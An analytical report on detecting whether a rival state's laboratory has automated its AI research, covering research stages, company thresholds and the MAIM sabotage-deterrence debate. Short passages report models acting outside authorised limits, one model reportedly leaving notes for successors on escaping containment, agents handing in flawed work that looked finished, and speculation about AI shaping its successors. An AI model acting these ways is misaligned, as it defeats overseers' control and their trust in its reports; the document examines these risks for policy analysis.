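# Detecting that a rival has automated its own AI research

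## What automated AI research is and why rivals watch for it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. It consists of choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share of it inside the leading companies, and some of those companies hope to automate most of the rest. Full automation would mean that AI systems run the whole process without human direction.

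A government's intelligence analysts may have to judge whether the people in a foreign rival's laboratory still direct the research or mostly look on while machines direct it, even when the laboratory has the same buildings, roughly the same staff and the same chips as last year. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could sideline its researchers before its hiring and firing changed, so headcount would be a poor guide. The judgement matters because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, full automation by one state would give its rivals grounds for sabotage.

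### The work, stage by stage

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Real projects constantly return to earlier stages, but the division makes it possible to ask what a machine would do at each one.

Choosing ideas means coming up with them and deciding which to test. A researcher might suspect that a new training technique will improve a model, or want to know why a model behaves oddly on a test. An AI system running this stage would propose hypotheses, rank them and commit the laboratory's resources to the ones it chose. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standardised tests of AI performance), and in some cases beat human experts.

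Evidence about who originates ideas is thinner and relies on researchers' memories. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked its staff about two of its 2026 models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who handled pre-training (the initial training on large bodies of data) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Staff in post-training, the later phase that refines a model's behaviour, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Even participants in a long conversation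 can find it hard to say who originated an idea, so outsiders should not expect a clear answer.

Designing an experiment means turning the idea into something a computer can run, which requires writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. AI systems have been most useful for this work so far. At the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one company employee said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. In a case like his, a person still decides what the AI builds.

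Running a small experiment may take little more than starting the program. A large one runs across many machines, and somebody must watch for failures and step in when the training goes wrong. In automated research, an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little prompting, would start the job, read the logs and repair a stalled run. An agent that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at another. OpenAI's November account, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents' unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

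The last stage of the research cycle is analysis. AI systems already draw the charts and pick out patterns across many runs. It is harder for them to interpret an unexpected result or decide whether to believe it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes agents producing work that looked finished but contained mistakes and needed substantial human correction. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may therefore move towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly, in which case a laboratory could still look full of busy staff.

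So machines might take part in all four stages while people still direct the research, provided that people make the decisions that connect one stage to the next. OpenAI described its own laboratory this way in September 2026, in the earlier of two posts titled *Research acceleration*. The company wrote that its staff still choose what to work on and which findings are worth following up, and that people decide whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. Those decisions may take very little time. If people stopped making them, it would be the largest change in the laboratory and one of the hardest to see.

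*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases, and adds decisions about where to put resources and the communication of findings. Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. An intelligence analyst should take seriously Epoch's warning that future systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list built from human workflows would miss. For instance, AI systems doing research might never need to write a summary memo if they had other ways to communicate.

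### Assistance, automation, acceleration and explosion

In AI-assisted research, AI does part of the work of AI R&D and people still direct it. In fully automated research, AI does all the work without human direction. Acceleration means that AI capabilities improve faster than before. An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which better AI systems build still better ones at a rising pace. None of these guarantees the next, though people often describe them as successive stages.

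AI assistance can stop short of full automation. Toner and colleagues describe one way this could happen using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If a hypothetical laboratory used AI to do 80% of its work ten times faster, it would move about 3.6 times faster overall. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would move only five times faster, because people would still need as long as before for their fifth of the work. The same report describes another possibility, an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress might then be very rapid while people remained central to it.

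Fully automating AI research might only continue the present trend in capabilities rather than accelerate it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Shortages of computing power could hold back progress, and so could diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more research than the last. In the workshop's "fizzle" scenario, AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements it finds are too small to keep compounding, and capabilities level off early. The "explosion" scenario begins the same way, so an observer could not tell the two apart at first. In that scenario, a productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, as faster research removes the obstacles to still faster research.

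Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers a great deal. It is still disputed whether today's partial automation has sped up AI progress. Fist and colleagues compare Anthropic's own benchmarking, which suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, with Epoch AI's index, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI's index deserves more weight because it is independent, though a general index could be slow to show a change that had only just begun.

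Discussions of automated AI research are harder to follow because people use its terms loosely. The companies favor "recursive self-improvement". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains it as AI designing and building the next generation of models with little human intervention, which comes close to full automation. In November, OpenAI defined it more broadly as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which a good coding assistant might satisfy. "Automated AI R&D" is also broad, since both Toner and colleagues and Fist and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up the work. An analyst who reads either term in a rival's announcement learns little without knowing how the rival defines it.

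### Compute and unreleased models

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Both use computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. An automated researcher would need compute for the inference that produces its ideas and code, and for its experiments, many of which involve training. Chan and colleagues observe that many copies of such a system could work in parallel and around the clock for as long as compute was available. The size of the research workforce would then depend more on chips than on recruitment.

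Compute also moves easily from one use to another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later published how its chip allocation changed over the following week in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) work that it analysed. The allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed, and someone counting the chips in use would have seen little sign that the research had shifted.

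Outsiders may not be able to see the models doing the research. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model on its own work, before or without releasing it. Researchers at the leading companies often start using new models before the public can, and Toner and colleagues expect that a company that valued its research advantage might keep its best model to itself for longer. Outsiders cannot test such a model or compare it with others, as they can with a released one, and its discoveries may reach them much later, as improvements in some other product.

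The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording doesn't rule out that an unreleased model reached it earlier. OpenAI has been more open than most, publishing two detailed accounts of its internal practice in one autumn, but it chose what to measure and when to publish. Toner and colleagues thought an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

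### An old idea and a current target

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. His contemporary I. J. Good described how this could happen in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

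Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and he called these aims the core thrust of its research programme (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal with a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI has kept the 2028 target, but it describes the system it wants as one that works under human supervision, so hitting the target would not by itself amount to full automation. The company also wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI", meaning complete recursive self-improvement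 by systems that keep to human intentions.

Its competitors have said similar things. Fist and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. They also quote Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in May that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improving AI. These forecasts come from people with products to sell and money to raise. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed that full automation was close and asked the US government to support an international effort to pace it. The signatories know the work first-hand, but Fist and colleagues note that they gave no specific justification for the claim. A foreign government would probably be unwise to ignore either the executives or the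 employees, since the companies are spending heavily on automating AI research.

### The rivals and their fears

The rival states are chiefly the United States and China. In both countries private companies do most of the advanced research, so each government is trying to understand foreign firms and may not know exactly what its own firms are doing. Neither country has a single programme. Epoch AI collected more than 1,600 job postings from six major Chinese AI companies and found that they had distinct strategies, much as American firms do (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An analyst judging whether "China" had automated its research would therefore need to know which company the evidence came from.

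One fear is of being outpaced. If automation rapidly accelerated AI research, a small lead could become a large one before the other side understood what was happening. Anthropic's Claude Mythos marked a significant jump in cyber capability. In the most worrying scenarios that Fist and colleagues describe, jumps at least that large would arrive every week or even every day. The side without such systems would have little time to prepare its defences.

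How far this fear is justified depends partly on whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some of the experts whom Toner and colleagues convened thought it obviously would. Others expected AI systems to need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before they could do much in manufacturing or biology. If the second group is right, a rival would have time to respond between the automation of research inside a laboratory and its effects outside. Nobody has the data to settle the disagreement. The cyber case is more pressing in the meantime, because breaking into computers draws on much the same coding skill as AI research.

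The other fear is that the rival will lose control of its own systems. As machines take over more of the research, people understand less of it and have less time to check it. An AI system with unwanted goals might then use the research process to pursue them, for instance by shaping its successors. This remains speculative, though less so than it was. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported incidents in 2026 in which models acted outside their authorised limits. Fist and colleagues also mention reports that one OpenAI model, during a test of its cyber skills, left instructions for future models on how to escape containment, though they add that the location and contents of those notes remain unclear. Harm from an uncontrolled system could cross borders, so a state could have reason to worry about a rival's automation even if it felt sure of its own lead.

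The two fears suggest different policies. A state that expects to be outpaced has reason to speed up its own research or obstruct its rival's. If it mainly fears an accident in the other country's laboratories, it has some reason to help that country avoid one. Fist and colleagues, who write for American policymakers and cannot speak for Beijing, recommend preparing for both. They want US intelligence agencies to improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development, and Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

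## Why deterrence proposals make automated research the trigger for sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that fear of being outpaced and fear of an accident in a rival's laboratory both lead to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Their strategy has three parts: keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, staying competitive, and deterring any state from a bid for AI dominance, which is the part called MAIM.

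### The argument

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the most worrying bid for AI dominance as an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs fully automates AI research and designs the next generation. The paper gives the example of one AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and whose owner runs 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Even if AI research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

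The tenfold speed-up is a supposition, though it sounds cautious given that those copies would, on paper, do a million researcher-years of work every year. By Amdahl's law, research cannot go ten times faster if more than a tenth of the original work takes as long as before. Waiting for large experiments to finish could alone take up that tenth, and more copies would not shorten the wait unless they got more chips or found experiments that needed less computing power. The illustration also starts with an AI that can already do world-class research, and building one is the hardest part.

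The next step in the argument is that the only state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say this speed matters more than any particular weapon. They think it might even let a state escape nuclear deterrence, though nobody has shown that it would.

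If the recursion works, though, it threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. If the rival keeps control, every other state is at its mercy. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, since nobody could enforce them afterwards; Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. If the rival loses control, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider especially likely during a recursion, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies. Other states therefore have reason to act without knowing which will happen, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is complete.

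That last step is a prediction about governments, and it holds only if they believe the earlier steps, find the project in time, have a way to stop it, and would rather risk a conflict than wait. They would not need proof that a recursion leads to dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot stake their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. This is a reasonable account of how a frightened government might think, but it also means that a government could attack because of a mistaken belief as readily as a correct one.

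### Why the trigger is an activity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the term too vague to be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be vacuous and would not change what the rival expected. Two engineers in the same laboratory could disagree about whether they had built it. But someone with enough access could investigate whether AIs or people are running the laboratory's research.

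A benchmark score would be a more exact trigger than "AGI", but it measures what a model can do, not how it is used, and a state might use a very capable model only to write software for banks. Rivals also cannot test unreleased models. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that AI tends to improve across the board, so a model built to be the best programmer will probably be better at AI research too. A limit on research ability would therefore also apply to ordinary commercial products.

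Hendrycks also thinks the danger lies in the recursion. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, he called it "the most credible path to a superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A threat against only that activity would, in principle, leave a state free to continue AI-assisted research. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat would push developers towards less risky methods.

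The same post claimed that a recursion would be "discernible and disruptable". Hendrycks and Khoja support this by pointing out that, in 2025, AI development needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put easily underground, and that most laboratories had lax security. The size of the data centres means that a rival could find them, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival could tell what the chips inside were doing. Lax security is better evidence, because a laboratory's internal records might show who was making the decisions. But companies can improve their security, and a company about to automate its research would have a strong reason to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

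Using an activity as the trigger also makes monitoring harder, because an activity can start and stop quickly. Once a laboratory has a capable enough system, its managers could hand research over to the system in an afternoon and take it back the next morning. A reactor, by contrast, takes years to build and remains as physical evidence.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to make clear that the rival has crossed a line, a state can use an early, limited act of sabotage to signal this. MIRI suggests another reason to escalate gradually, which is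 that the attacker may not know whether the milder measures work until it has tried them.

The rungs require very different amounts of evidence. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology programmes and need only a suspicion to do so. A government considering an attack on another nuclear power's territory would want to be nearly certain that the recursion was real. Spying, the lowest rung, also supplies the information for deciding about all the others. This makes the rungs harder to separate than the ladder suggests, because a laboratory that discovers a foreign spy may be unable to tell whether the spy came to gather information or to prepare an attack.

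### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Neither attacks, because neither could escape retaliation. Under MAD, a government can deter an attack without being able to stop the first missile, as long as its weapons would survive and its enemy knows they would.

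MAIM works by preventing the act. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and they accept that it involves preemption where MAD involves retaliation. It therefore depends on detecting the act while it is under way. A government that recognised a recursion only after it had produced a superintelligence would be too late to prevent it and, if the argument about dominance is right, would have no second strike. A false alarm, on the other hand, might lead a government to attack a nuclear power over ordinary research.

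In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that AI has them. Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of these doubts in September 2025.

| What supports nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja in defence of MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch | A recursion is a specific activity, and an ambiguous line can still deter |
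| A visible attack | States could hide projects, and outsiders could misjudge them | Big data centres are hard to conceal, and transparency measures could help |
| A known attacker | Attacks that use AI could be hard to trace | Sabotage can deter even if nobody can attribute it |
| Forces that survive a first strike | It is unclear whether they would | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation that works | Sabotage might fail, or the victim might rebuild | AI development is vulnerable now, and protecting it would be slow and costly |
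| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI might escape | The risk of escape gives other states more reason to intervene |
| A shared understanding of the rules | Few governments think in these terms yet | Norms change, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The replies about attribution and retaliation are good. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that they sometimes wrote as if MAIM were about attacks by AIs, when it is about attacks on AI projects. The reply about visibility is weaker. Large buildings are hard to hide, but Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that a rival could judge how dangerous the AI inside was, and seeing the building would not resolve that doubt.

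Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM "inverts" the logic it borrows from MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the standing policy of both. Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the difference, but they say the comparison with MAD was a teaching aid and their case depends on features peculiar to AI.

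### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI took a different approach and asked what any deterrent needs. Drawing on earlier work by Mazarr among others, it arrived at seven conditions:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
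5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the red line. MIRI illustrates its framework with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which meets these three conditions reasonably well. China could not invade without starting a large attack, the United States would see it, and both governments understand roughly where the line is, even though Washington keeps its exact response ambiguous.

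A red line at full automation does worse. It would fail condition 1 if a state could win a decisive lead while people still made a few of the decisions. That is possible, since on some definitions an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation. A laboratory could then stay within the line by keeping a handful of researchers in charge, and still gain most of the advantage the line was meant to prevent. MIRI's strongest objection concerns condition 2. It thinks acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, are so close to dangerous ones that rivals would have to watch more closely and respond faster than seems practical. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from outside. Condition 3 is easier to meet in broad terms. A government can announce that it will not tolerate fully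 automated research, but defining exactly what that covers is harder.

MIRI called the lack of an effective, clear and monitorable red line the major problem with MAIM. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place, both of which are easier to see. That would also delay much harmless AI. MIRI accepts this delay more readily than most governments would, because it wants states to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI altogether.

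The conditions about credible threats (4 and 5) are also open to doubt. MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects more often than it ends them. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. The author had yet to see sabotage stop AI development in a game, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

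China might hesitate to attack American data centres because the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar fact to support MAIM. They conclude that a vague threat can deter, because American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear reply, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. They may be right, but if this threat protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres. China would then find the upper rungs of the escalation ladder harder to use than MAIM requires.

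### Whether a recursion would bring a decisive lead

In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and saw capabilities advancing at a pace that others could absorb. They doubted that one country would suddenly pull far ahead. They also thought that China could probably steal a leading model and that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to keep a deterrent.

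Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the present gap is a poor guide, because a recursion could enlarge it quickly. With their tenfold speed-up, a country with a six-month head start would make five years' worth of progress, at today's pace, before its rival began. The rival might then start its own recursion and follow the same path six months behind, though whether it could would depend partly on its chips. In a later article, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power could keep it from competing even if it stole a copy of the same model.

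The country in front would also have to turn its five years of progress into military power during those six months. Mazarr expects this to be slow, because scientists would have to validate new discoveries and factories would have to make new equipment. He also thinks that superintelligence will arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. Delaney observes that states can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might miss dozens of warheads. These are strong reasons to doubt that a recursion would bring dominance within months, but weaker reasons for a government to stake its survival on that doubt. MAIM depends mainly on how governments see that risk.

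### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that the threat of sabotage was "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since the state pursuing total dominance is doing the coercing. Their answer works if the project is a bid for dominance, but a company might automate its research just to cut costs or beat a competitor, and that could look the same from abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that everyone would regard a missile strike on a data centre as a grave escalation, while few people yet see building a superintelligence that way.

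Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat might not deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting its own AI development leaves a state essentially as badly off as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses the programme either way. A state would then have little to lose by carrying on and hoping that the sabotage failed.

Let *V* be the value of a successful recursion to the state attempting it, and *p* the chance that sabotage stops it. Let *D* be any extra harm the state suffers if sabotage succeeds, beyond losing its AI programme, and *A* the value of the AI research it could safely keep if it gave up the recursion. Ignoring the expense of the race itself, attempting the recursion is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, and giving it up is worth *A*. In their objection, Rehman and colleagues in effect set *A* and *D* to zero, so attempting the recursion is the better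 choice whenever sabotage has any chance of failing.

Hendrycks and Khoja can answer both points. First, the upper rungs of the ladder add to *D*, because they threaten more than the AI programme. MIRI accepts that this could make the threat strong enough, but warns that it replaces deterrence by making the project fail, which is fairly stable, with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate. Second, *A* need not be zero. If the trigger is full automation, a state can give that up and keep its AI-assisted research. Suppose *V* is 10, sabotage works nine times in ten and there is no extra punishment. The recursion is then worth 1 to the state attempting it, so any permitted research worth more than 1 would be reason enough to hold back. If sabotage worked only half the time, the permitted research would have to be worth more than 5.

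A state can count on keeping *A* only if its rivals can tell assisted research from automated research. If they cannot, they may sabotage a state that has complied, which makes complying less attractive. False alarms would therefore weaken the deterrent as well as risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it is a weaker claim than that MAIM would deter every state.

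The RAND critics worried most about mistakes. They argued that because there is no obvious moment when a project becomes dangerous, each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed red lines and verification would reduce the danger. They are probably right that the fear would exist anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to act on a particular sign is under more pressure to act when it thinks it has seen that sign, and the verification that would reassure it does not yet exist.

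### What governments seem to believe

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal did not make clear whether it was a prediction of how states would behave or a recommendation. Delaney's later article separates the two and gives probabilities for the prediction, based on his own judgement, in a scenario where the United States leads and China is deciding whether to attack. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months, and if it did so, another 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. For anyone worried about sabotage, the 42% chance of the first two is more useful, because it also counts attacks that do not make the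 United States back down.

Mazarr's evidence on Chinese official views is second-hand, but he writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American officials, he says, assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Views may have shifted since his essay, which predates OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had reached its research-intern goal. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more inclined than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If so, Beijing may be in no hurry to threaten anyone, but it could also be slow to recognise a recursion and then react in alarm.

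RAND researchers have since proposed policies that do not rely on the threat of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop answers to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and he expects this intelligence to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. A government following his plan would still want to know whether a rival had automated its research, but it could tolerate more uncertainty because it would not be deciding whether to strike. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure so that it could survive an attack.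 If China did the same, each country would find it harder to learn what the other was doing.

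## Deciding what would count as automated research

Analysts who want to know whether a rival has automated its AI research must first decide what would count, because each definition calls for different evidence. If automation means that machines do most of the work, they need to know how people and AI systems divide the tasks. If it means that machines are in charge, they need to know who picks the projects and who can overrule a decision. If it means that progress has sped up, they need measurements of the rival's best models over many months, including unreleased ones.

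Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to be hard. They list defining escalation thresholds among AI's "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems with ambiguous requirements, but class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres as a "tame" technical problem. Their classification implies that a government would find it easier to work out how to carry out an attack than to decide when to launch one.

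### The thresholds in use

The strictest definitions come from policy papers. "Superintelligence Strategy" defines an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D", a definition Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Fist and colleagues reserve "fully automated" for AI R&D in which AI systems run the entire process.

Neither wording specifies what a person may still do. A chief executive who sets the budget and asks for a better model is presumably not running the research. A scientist who picks which of the AI's experiments to repeat on a larger scale probably is, and if "entire" is taken literally, that scientist alone would keep the laboratory below the threshold. Fist and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. A laboratory at 99% would still fall short of their definition, and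 whether that mattered would depend on which tasks people still did.

The loosest definition counts any use of AI that speeds up the research. It suits CSET, the Georgetown centre that hosted the July 2025 workshop, because CSET wants to follow the trend from its beginning. It would be a poor trigger for sabotage, because the leading companies had already met it by the time of the workshop.

OpenAI's two goals, the research intern and the automated researcher planned for 2028, describe what a system can do with people in charge of it. A company could build either system and hardly use it.

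OpenAI also has levels for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the High level if it had the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached the Critical level if it could fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI said it would accept either of two signs alone as evidence of full automation. One was an AI agent better than any human research scientist, and the other was a new generation of model developed in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months.

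The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill from June 2026 quoted by Fist and colleagues, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Acceleration alone would qualify, which makes this much broader than full automation. A company might also have to report a model it had never used for research.

Anthropic uses two measures. For the division of labour between people and AI, it applies Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the intermediate levels that matter most. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out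 what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

Anthropic's other yardstick is speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

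1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Nothing in these conditions requires AI to be in charge.

### Work, decisions and speed

These thresholds measure different combinations of how much of the work AI does, whether AI or people decide what to do next, and how fast capabilities improve. A laboratory can score high on one of these factors and low on another.

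AI can do nearly all the work while people make the decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, distinguishes carrying out set tasks from deciding which problems matter. Writing code takes many hours, whereas choosing which experiment should get more chips may take ten minutes. An analyst who measured automation in hours of labour could therefore get a figure close to 100% while people still made every important choice. A laboratory might also let an AI system choose its projects and leave much of the engineering to staff, though this is less likely.

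A laboratory could also automate all its research without speeding it up. Fist and colleagues say this could happen if compute or data is short, or if AI improves at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but not at messier ones. An analyst who watched only for a jump in capabilities would then miss the event named in MAIM.

Progress could also speed up a great deal before full automation, while people are still in charge. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report in May and thought that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility, which could be dangerous in its own right. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automated research. A company that doubled its chips might well improve its models faster, which is why Anthropic's second condition is necessary. OpenAI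 had the same difficulty in September, when it reported that each of its active experimenters was running more experiments than before. The increase had coincided with heavier use of Codex, but the company's compute had also grown significantly.

### What the companies said in September 2026

OpenAI published its figures on 6 September, and Anthropic followed on the 17th with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's closest statement about speed is in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

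| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour | AI led 26% of AI R&D work, and either led or collaborated on more than 90% |
| Who decided | People set priorities, judged ideas and results, and chose whether to scale, pause or deploy systems | People supervised the work that AI led, and no measured area was fully autonomous |
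| How fast progress ran | Many staff had the impression that AI was meaningfully accelerating research, but OpenAI gave no overall figure | Significantly faster with AI, but less than twice as fast |

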